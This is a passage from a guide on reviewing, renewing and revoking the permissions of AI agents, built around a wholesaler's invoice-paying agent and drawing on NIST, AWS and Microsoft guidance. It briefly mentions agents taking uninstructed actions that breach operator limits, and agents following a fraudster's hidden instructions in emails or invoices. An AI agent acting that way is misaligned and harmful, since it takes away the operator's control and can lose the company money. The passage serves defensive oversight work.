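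People may also find specific limits easier to accept than an all-or-nothing choice. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested software that lets users approve boundaries, such as where an action may apply, instead of whole tools. Fifteen of 16 users preferred it both to approving whole tools and to leaving the decision to a language model. Sixteen people are too few to predict what a finance department would prefer, and their preference does not show that the boundaries they chose were safe.

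Renewing permissions for a shorter term limits how long an agent can misuse them, while renewing fewer permissions limits what it can do. If the wholesaler renewed all six permissions for 30 days, the agent would have less time to misuse the permission to edit bank details, but it could do as much damage on any one day as before.

A countersignature is useful only if the agent cannot supply it, so it has to reach the payment system directly. The person who signs also needs to see the account number and the invoice, not just the agent's summary.

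### Objections to narrowing by default

One objection to narrowing by default is that it will cut permissions for rare but important work. This is a serious problem for systems that decide from usage alone. McPeak, a security engineer at Netflix, describes how the company automatically removed unused permissions from its applications. Such a system would cut off an agent that posts year-end adjustments. Under narrowing by default, an accountant can keep the agent's permission by writing "adjustments on 31 December". The rule will still cut a rarely used permission if nobody at the renewal knows about the work, as may happen after an experienced owner leaves.

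Even a reviewer who knows the work may remove more access than intended. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing service that rewrites one access rule as three simpler ones. The new rules look equivalent, but the one that blocks private photographs also stops owners from seeing their own. AWS's software compares every request the old and new rules could allow, and reports that the new rules are less permissive. The developer can then correct them before any user loses access. A company whose rules are not in a form that software can analyse will have to find such mistakes by testing.

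Staff may also respond to narrowing by asking for too much at the start, which they already do without that threat. Security Boulevard's *least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) describes people who try one permission after another, then give up and request every action on Amazon's storage service. AWS's *Least Privilege Review* reports that developers in a hurry often ask for permissions they do not need. Removing excess permissions at renewal is more valuable when first requests are too broad. But if removal is common and getting a permission back takes weeks, people have good reason to ask for even more next time.

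The most troubling response would be sharing credentials. If the invoice agent lost a permission on a busy morning, a clerk could let it log in with her own account. It would then have all her access, the logs would show her name, and the expiry date on the agent's grant would no longer matter. This would be worse than renewing the unnecessary permission. The payment system can make sharing harder by accepting only credentials tied to the agent's own software, and the company can look for signs of sharing, such as activity on a clerk's account throughout the night. The company also has to give the clerk a faster legitimate way to get help.

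Each of these objections is stronger when restoring access is slow. Security teams at Netflix could add permissions back, and a self-service tool could grant them directly, according to Security Boulevard. Self-service is reasonable for access to a test database, but for a permission to release payments, it would let the person who wants the access approve it. The company therefore needs an approver for that permission who can answer quickly.

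### Trial removal and temporary restoration

A company can test the removal of a permission before making it final. If Vos had started two weeks early, on day 76, he could have asked the IT team to block any payment the agent tried to release on a working day. Finance staff would have released those payments themselves. If they managed without delays, he would have some evidence that the agent did not need to release payments on working days. But a test over two ordinary weeks would not show whether staff could handle the rush at the end of the quarter.

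The best time for such a trial is before the old grant expires, while the permission is still within the old ceiling and the company can switch it back on without issuing a new grant. If Vos waits until after the renewal, he can restore the doubtful permission easily only if the new ceiling includes it, and including it leaves the company with the risk he hoped to remove.

The IT team should also check how to reverse the trial. Under Parecki's OAuth proposal, a replacement refresh token can't have more scope than the one the client presents. If the team removes the payment permission by narrowing the refresh token, it might need a new authorization to restore that permission. Blocking payments at the payment system instead would leave the token unchanged.

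If a company finds after the renewal that it removed too much, it can restore the permission for a single piece of work. Suppose everyone who can release payments is ill on day 130. The finance director could let the agent release three named invoices by six o'clock that evening. This goes beyond the new ceiling, so it is a new grant, though a very small one. It should expire automatically and leave the 90-day grant unchanged. If the same thing happens every month, Vos should reconsider the permission at the next renewal, using the monthly requests as evidence.

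### The invoice agent's renewal

Suppose Vos gets these answers to his remaining questions about the wholesaler's renewal. The invoice folder and the order system hold no new kinds of data, and the payment tool still enforces its limit. The new model handles the test invoices correctly and rejects every version of the fraudster's email. Of the 12 payments the agent released, seven were for less than 1,000 euros each and fell due at weekends, when nobody was at work. It released the other five on working days, when a colleague could have done so.

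Vos approves the reading and drafting permissions. The finance director agrees to a limited permission to release payments, but only for 30 days, because the new model has a short record.

| Permission on day 0 | What Vos found | Reassessing renewal | Copying renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Invoices will keep arriving | Kept until day 180 | Kept until day 180 |
| Read purchase orders | The agent will keep matching them to invoices | Kept until day 180 | Kept until day 180 |
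| Draft payments | Matched invoices still lead to payments | Kept until day 180 | Kept until day 180 |
| Release payments up to 5,000 euros | The agent needs this only for small payments at weekends | Limited to weekends until day 120, at most 1,000 euros per payment and 2,000 per weekend, to accounts that a person has confirmed by telephone | Any day until day 180, up to 5,000 euros per payment, with no total |
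| Edit supplier bank details | The records project ended on day 70 and the agent never used the permission | Removed | The agent may change any supplier's account number |
| Send email outside the company | 31 of the 40 emails were for the finished project and nine were about mismatched invoices | Limited to a fixed template, sent only to the supplier whose invoice does not match | Any message to any outside address |

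The renewal that reassesses each permission keeps three unchanged, limits two and removes one. It also gives the email tool its own account, which ends the agent's access to the address book, access that was never on the list. The renewal that copies the old permissions keeps all six and leaves the address book open.

The email permission will let the agent send far fewer kinds of message, but its purpose is new. In Zhang and Zhang's detailed model, authority counts as narrower only if it also serves the same goal or part of it, so Vos has to approve the new purpose explicitly.

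Under the changed payment permission, the agent can release no more than 10,000 euros before the finance director reviews the permission again, because a 30-day term can include at most five weekends. If the renewal copied the old permission instead, the agent could release ten payments of 5,000 euros on the first morning.

The new limits require one change to the safeguards. A colleague has agreed to read the Friday list of payments the agent released, but a payment made on Saturday would not appear on it for six days. Vos moves the check to Monday morning, when the bank is more likely to recover the money.

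The company also gives up some convenience. If an invoice for 3,000 euros falls due on a Sunday, somebody has to release the payment on Friday or the supplier waits until Monday. If a mismatch does not fit the email template, a clerk has to write to the supplier. Vos can record these cases and ask for a higher limit or a second template if they become common.

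## How often to review, who reviews and what can be automatic

Henrik Vos could look closely at the invoice agent because it was the only renewal he had to review. Suppose the wholesaler eventually has 200 agent grants, each with a 90-day term. That makes about 800 renewals a year, or 400 hours of review at half an hour each. Few people read that many forms as carefully as they read the first, and a check is worth doing only if the reviewer is likely to notice a change and act on it.

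People who agree that renewal should reassess a grant disagree about how to do it. Some want a person to review every grant in full at every expiry. Others would let software renew a grant if the facts behind it haven't changed. A more radical proposal is to stop issuing long-lived grants and decide access for each task or action.

### A full review at every expiry

With a full review, nobody has to predict which facts will matter. Vos learned that nine of the agent's emails served a purpose nobody had approved, that the Friday list of payments might have gone unread, and that a fraudster knew the details of an open invoice. None of these was a condition on the form from day 0, so software that compared the form with current facts would have missed them all. Regular reviews also keep the owner familiar with the agent, which helps when something goes wrong between renewals.

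A company with five agents should probably choose this option. It would take about ten hours a year, less time than building a more sophisticated system.

Full reviews are difficult at scale. According to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), companies will soon deploy agents by the thousand. With 2,000 grants, full reviews would take 4,000 hours a year, the work of more than two full-time employees. Microsoft's advice on access reviews warns that quality may suffer if reviews are too frequent or reviewers too few, leaving too many or too few people with access. The advice mostly concerns employees and guests, and Microsoft gives no measurements to support the warning.

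### Automatic renewal while nothing has changed

Automatic renewal can look like copying, but here the software has to check the reasons for a grant before it reissues the permissions. For the invoice agent, Vos could record these conditions:

- The company still pays suppliers by matching invoices to purchase orders.
- The agent runs the model version and instructions named on the form.
- Vos still works in accounts payable.
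- Every tool has the version and definition that the company approved.
- Somebody has signed the list of released payments every Monday.

If all five conditions hold on the expiry date, the software renews the grant. If any fails, it sends the renewal to Vos with the failed condition at the top. With similar conditions on the day 0 form, software could have caught the end of the records project, Ruiz's move, the new model and the email tool's contact search. People would see only the renewals with something to investigate, which should keep them more alert than reading a stack of unchanged forms.

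Automatic renewal can miss a problem if nobody thought of a condition that would catch it. An agent can also change in ways too small to break any condition, and a run of automatic renewals can hide how long ago a person last reviewed the agent.

Limiting consecutive automatic renewals deals with part of this. If the wholesaler allows three in a row, a person reviews every grant about once a year. For 200 grants, that takes 100 hours. If 5 percent of the 600 automatic checks find a change, the extra reviews take another 15 hours. The total, 115 hours, is less than a third of the time that fully reviewing every renewal would take.

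The company can also test the software before relying on it. Microsoft advises starting with reviews whose results do not take effect automatically. The wholesaler could run its comparison for one term while people still review every grant, then check each case where the software would have renewed a permission that a reviewer removed. Those cases show which conditions are missing from the forms.

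### Access for one task or action

An agent that never holds access for long has little to renew. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece, gives the example of Emily, a hypothetical employee who asks her company's assistant for view access to a dashboard about a customer called Acme. The process has several steps:

1. Her login establishes who she is, and the agent finds the dashboard in a catalogue limited to what she may discover.
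2. A policy check confirms that she works on the Acme account and may request viewing access.
3. The agent shows her the exact request, and she confirms it.
4. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action allowed, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
5. The request system compares the submission with this record and accepts it once.

The agent's authority expires if unused. If the agent resends a request because the reply got lost, it receives the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The agent needs a new confirmation for a different dashboard or a higher level of access. A thief who stole this authority could therefore do almost nothing with it.

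The *CreepScope* workflows had no stale access when each capability was removed right after the step that required it, although the researchers told the software which steps needed which capabilities. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026), another opinion piece, argues that companies should be able to revoke permissions in real time instead of reviewing them quarterly. It still recommends that long-lived agents justify their access regularly.

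When a system decides access separately for each action, the rule that issues the access still needs to be reviewed. Suppose Emily leaves the Acme account and nobody updates the record. The policy check will keep passing, and each new permission will look as if somebody had just decided to give it. The rule could go on issuing permissions this way for years, even though each one lasts no more than a few minutes.

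The wholesaler could use the same approach for weekend payments. A rule might issue a single-use permission whenever an invoice under 1,000 euros matches its order and a person has confirmed the account by telephone. Vos would no longer renew the agent's payment permission, but he would still have to check whether staff are absent at weekends, whether 1,000 euros is still a sensible limit and whether anyone makes the telephone calls. The rule therefore needs an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, as the grant did.

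A person could instead decide on each action, which would avoid a standing rule but take far more time. The invoice agent's first 90 days included 952 payments and emails. At one minute each, approving them all would take almost 16 hours, compared with half an hour for a quarterly renewal.

The proposals are fairly compatible. Software can issue short-lived access under a rule, renew the rule while its recorded conditions hold, and send it to a person when those conditions fail or nobody has reviewed it for a year. The company then has to decide which rules are too dangerous to renew automatically, which depends partly on how well people review them.

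### How well people review access

Research on people's access suggests that it is hard to review well. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people who review access in organisations and found problems with the scale and frequency of reviews, their technical complexity, exceptional cases and human error. They then designed an interface that shows the context a reviewer needs, such as users' jobs and the history of their access, and compared it with two commercial systems. Reviewers using the new interface were more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Better information may therefore speed up reviews more than it improves their accuracy. Faster reviews are still useful, but a company should not assume that adding usage data to a form will make its reviewers notice more.

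Vendors' figures mostly describe volume. RSA, which sells identity software, claims 52 million entitlement reviews at one client. Making those decisions by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 144,000 hours. The figure is an argument for automation, which RSA sells, but it doesn't measure how many decisions were right.

For agents, the available figures concern approvals of single actions. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users approve carelessly.

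An approval rate is a poor measure of a reviewer for the same reason. Suppose 5 percent of renewals contain a permission that is no longer justified. A reviewer who caught all of these would approve 95 percent of renewals unchanged, and one who approved everything without reading it would approve 100 percent. Their approval rates would differ by only 5 percentage points.

A company can measure its reviewers more directly by planting mistakes. The wholesaler's security team could add an unnecessary permission to some renewal forms, without giving it to the agent, and count how many the reviewers remove. If they catch 12 of 20, the company can estimate that a check finds about 60 percent of such permissions. With only 20 tests, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, but even a rough estimate is better than the guess used in the earlier cost calculation.

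Reviewers may become less careful when requests are frequent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments about agent identity, warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve requests by reflex to keep their work moving. It compares this with an attack in which a thief sends a victim repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. The comparison shows that an attacker can exploit fatigue, though NIST gives no figures for agents. It mentions one remedy, an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions, which can reduce the number of requests.

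Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory, when phones listed an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the list. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. These were consumers choosing apps for themselves, so a finance director who has to answer for lost money may do better.

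Since Android 11, released in 2020, Google has no longer relied on attention alone, and its phone software withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that have not been used for several months. An app can ask for the permissions again when the phone's owner next opens it. Removal is a reasonable default here because the person who can restore the permission is holding the phone when the app needs it. An AI agent, however, may need a withdrawn permission at night, when nobody is available to restore it.

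The phone rule also measures use of the whole app, so an app that its owner opens every week can keep a permission it never uses. The same would be true of most agents. The invoice agent refreshes its token every hour, so a rule that applied only to inactive agents would never have removed its permission to edit bank details.

### NIST's existing rules and its work on agents

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, combines scheduled reviews with reviews after particular events. It binds US federal agencies, and many private companies follow it voluntarily. It requires organisations to review accounts for compliance at intervals they choose, which could be every month or every year. They must also notify the people who manage an account when its user leaves or transfers, or when the need for access changes. Optional additions cover disabling expired or inactive accounts and reviewing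 whether users still need their privileges.

SP 800-37, NIST's guide to managing risk, covers the approval of whole computer systems. A senior official accepts the risk of running a system, sometimes until a fixed date. Reauthorization can happen when that date arrives (time-driven) or when the system, its surroundings or the known threats change significantly (event-driven). The official can then order a review from scratch or one focused on what changed. A system under good continuous monitoring can instead move to "ongoing authorization", in which the official reviews current evidence at set intervals and after important events. Automatic renewal with recorded conditions applies much the same idea to a single agent.

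SP 800-37 also covers a change of official. The successor reads the existing approval and the evidence for it, then either accepts the risk by signing a new decision or starts a reauthorization. Vos was in much the same situation when he took over from Ruiz.

Neither document was written for agents that choose their own actions, and NIST is now working on that problem. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

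The August post supports parts of all three approaches. NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials and says that temporary agents need temporary authorizations. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval.

In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent's actions should go into a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and plans a practice guide with worked examples.

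These principles favour expiry and human review of dangerous access, but they do not specify how often a company should review a grant or when software may renew one. A company that needs a procedure before the practice guide is published has to decide these itself.

### Choosing the intervals

AWS advises companies to match the frequency of review to an agent's risk. It warns against reviewing only once a year or after incidents, and against giving every agent the same schedule. It considers agents high-risk if they have broad permissions, tools that can change things or access to live business data. AWS also recommends reviewing automated findings weekly, starting with the most serious, and setting up immediate alerts for when anybody changes an agent's permissions.

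AWS lets its customers decide how often to hold formal reviews. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point for the wholesaler, but they are based on judgement, and the wholesaler should adjust them as it learns how often its grants change.

| Risk | Example | Automatic renewal | Longest time without a human review |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Low: the agent reads information that would do little harm if it leaked | Answering questions from published product manuals | Up to three times in a row | 360 days |
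| Medium: the agent reads private data or makes changes that staff can easily undo | Reading invoices and drafting payments | Once between human reviews | 180 days |
| High: the agent can move money, change access or send private data out freely | Releasing payments at weekends | Never | 90 days, or 30 while the evidence is new |

The low and medium tiers are based on 90-day terms. Vos set the reading and drafting permissions to expire on day 180, so the wholesaler could let software renew them that day, as long as a person reviews them by day 270. The payment permission expires on day 120, and the finance director has to decide again whether to grant it.

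A company should also classify permissions in combination, because reading private orders and emailing anyone are more dangerous together than apart. The invoice agent's email permission stays in the medium tier only because a fixed template limits what the agent can write and who receives it. If somebody removed the template, the permission would move to the high tier and need a new decision immediately.

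Temporary agents need a simpler rule. If the wholesaler creates an agent to sort one box of scanned receipts, its permissions should end when it finishes, with no renewal.

### Events that should trigger a review

If something changes the day after a review, a fixed schedule won't catch it until the next one. The company therefore needs a list of events that trigger an early review, and a way to learn of each event that doesn't depend on the agent reporting it.

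| Event | Where the signal comes from | What happens before anyone reviews the grant |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose ends | The project record | The permissions for that purpose stop |
| The owner moves or leaves | The staff system | High-risk permissions stop until somebody takes over |
| The model, instructions or rules change | The IT team's change record or the provider's notice | High-risk permissions stop until the agent passes its tests |
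| A tool gains a function or wider access | A comparison with the approved definition | The new function stays blocked |
| A safeguard fails | For example, nobody signs Monday's payment list | The permission that depends on it stops |
| An incident or a near miss | Finance staff, monitoring or another company's warning | The security team stops whatever could repeat it |

The last event needs a broad definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agent was following instructions, though not its operator's. The distinction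 helps investigators find the cause, but the definition is too narrow for deciding what to review, because the wholesaler loses the same amount of money whether its agent ignores a rule or follows a fraudster's instructions.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. One of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen an agent's containment before letting it resume. According to National Law Review, leaders should also be satisfied with a risk assessment before a deployment starts or resumes. A grant suspended after an incident should therefore stay suspended until a person lifts the suspension, even if the software finds that every recorded condition is met again.

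### What software may decide

Software can safely make a renewal decision if a person has already settled what should happen in each case. It can compare versions, dates, names and permission lists. It can stop a permission when a condition fails, and renew a low-risk or medium-risk one when every condition holds. If it can't check a condition, for example because the staff system is offline and can't confirm that the owner still works there, it should treat that condition as failed.

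A person has to decide when the outcome depends on a judgement that nobody has made yet:

- whether a new purpose is worth the risk
- whether to add access, raise a limit or exchange one permission for another
- whether to renew high-risk access
- whether an unused permission is still needed for rare work
- whether an agent may resume after an incident

The person who renews a permission should be suited to judge it, such as the finance director for payments. Software can prepare the decision by collecting the log, the test results and what has changed since the last review. If the software also recommends an answer, the security team should sometimes plant a wrong recommendation to see whether the reviewer catches it, because a reviewer who always agrees with the software adds nothing.

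A language model could also prepare these summaries, and might spot a change that nobody had listed as a condition. But a fraudster may have written the emails and invoices it reads. The model should therefore be able to send a renewal to a person for review, but never to approve one that the fixed conditions would have sent to a person.

The company also has to keep a record that distinguishes these decisions. AWS recommends timestamped findings, a note of what the company did about them and a sign-off for each review. For an automatic renewal, the wholesaler should add:

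- which conditions the software checked, and where it got each fact
- which permissions it renewed, and until when
- who wrote the conditions
- when a person last reviewed the grant, and what that person decided

The record of a human review should name the reviewer, state the reason for each permission and include a copy of what the reviewer saw. An auditor can then tell whether the reviewer decided on an approval from day 270 or it resulted from a comparison. Keeping a list of removed permissions also lets the company quickly restore one that it should not have removed.

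### When the reviewer does not answer

When a reviewer doesn't respond, the company can't tell whether the agent needs its access, because the reviewer may be ill, busy or unsure, or may have left. Some systems still have to do something when the deadline passes.

Microsoft lets customers choose what happens when reviewers do not respond. Its example plan sends a monthly review to a group of managers and gives them 48 hours to respond. If they do not, the system removes every account that has had no interactive login for 90 days. Customers can also let the system apply its own recommendations to anyone the reviewer has not considered. For employees, a recent login is at least weak evidence that they still use an application.

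Recent login activity is a much weaker basis for renewing an agent's permissions than a person's. A system that counted only logins by a person at a keyboard might recommend removing every agent, while one that counted token refreshes would recommend keeping every agent that was still running, whatever it was doing. A company that extends a login-based review to agents should base the automatic outcome on the recorded conditions and the level of risk.

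The best way to handle an unanswered request is to notice it early. The wholesaler's system could send the request on day 75, remind the owner on day 82 and pass the request to the deputy on day 85. If nobody has answered by day 90, high-risk permissions stop. The agent can keep its low-risk and medium-risk permissions for seven more days if every condition holds, so that a missed email doesn't leave the company unable to match invoices. After those seven days, these permissions stop too.

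The original grant should provide for the extension, because otherwise the system would be giving the agent access beyond its ceiling without anyone's approval. The extension should also happen only once per renewal. If the company could extend a grant by another week whenever nobody answered, it would again be renewing permissions by copying them, just at shorter intervals.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. If an agent monitors the temperature in a medicine store, it would be reckless to let it stop because a manager is on holiday. The company should name somebody who can renew the agent's permissions at any hour, and have a person take over the monitoring if the permissions still lapse. With a task this important, somebody needs to answer the renewal request, because an agent running without an owner may be failing without anyone noticing.

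### When a grant expires during work

A permission can also expire while an agent is halfway through a task. Suppose the payment permission ends at midnight on day 120, a Sunday, and the finance director has not renewed it. Shortly before midnight, the agent has three payments under way. It has drafted the first, the payment system has accepted the second and queued it for 00:30, and the bank accepted the third at 23:55.

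Stopping the agent's software at midnight would not stop the queued payment. Zhu and Wang warn in their September 2026 paper on revocation that queued work can still run after a company has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the agent's process end. They use the term "carrier" for anything that can preserve or use authority in this way, such as queued messages, timers, reservations and credentials passed to other agents.

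To end the authority itself, they propose a sequence that the wholesaler could follow at expiry:

1. The authorization system ends the old grant and issues nothing more under it.
2. Each service that can carry out a protected action sets up a fence, a point after which it rejects anything that relies on the old grant.
3. The services account for everything already in progress, including work passing from one service to another.
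4. A checker reports that the old authority has ended, that some of it is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell.

The order matters because the fences cannot all take effect at the same instant. If the bank's fence took effect at 00:02, a payment that arrived at 00:01 could still go through. Zhu and Wang allow this if the record shows that the bank accepted the payment before its fence took effect. They never treat a timeout as proof that the authority has ended.

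At the wholesaler, the payment that the bank accepted at 23:55 stands. The fence blocks the queued payment at 00:30. The draft can stay because the agent's permission to draft payments lasts until day 180. On Monday a member of the finance team can release the payments for both unpaid invoices.

If the finance director renews the permission on Monday, the payment system should recheck the queued payment against the new grant, as with the queued orders in Shajari's trading example, because the new limit may be lower.

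Authority is often withdrawn without warning, but an expiry date is known in advance, so a company can prepare for it. The wholesaler could stop the agent from starting payments after 23:00, leaving an hour for those in progress to settle. An agent that is moving thousands of records between databases may need longer, because stopping it halfway could leave both databases unusable. Its grant could include a final hour in which it may finish or undo the current batch but not begin another. The approver should set that hour when issuing the grant, while there is time to consider what the agent could do with it.

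Zhu and Wang tested their method in 17 prepared cases, and all ended as intended. The tests involved no outside provider, so they do not show how a real bank would respond. The problem does matter to people who handle incidents, though. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop identified credential revocation as an area needing more attention, and warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many services.

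Some services will not confirm that they have stopped accepting an old grant or list what is still in progress. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the checker must then report that it cannot tell whether the authority has ended. Before letting an agent release payments, the wholesaler should find out whether its bank can give that confirmation. If the bank can't, the wholesaler could keep every payment in its own queue until it is ready to send, so it can at least stop those the bank has not yet received.
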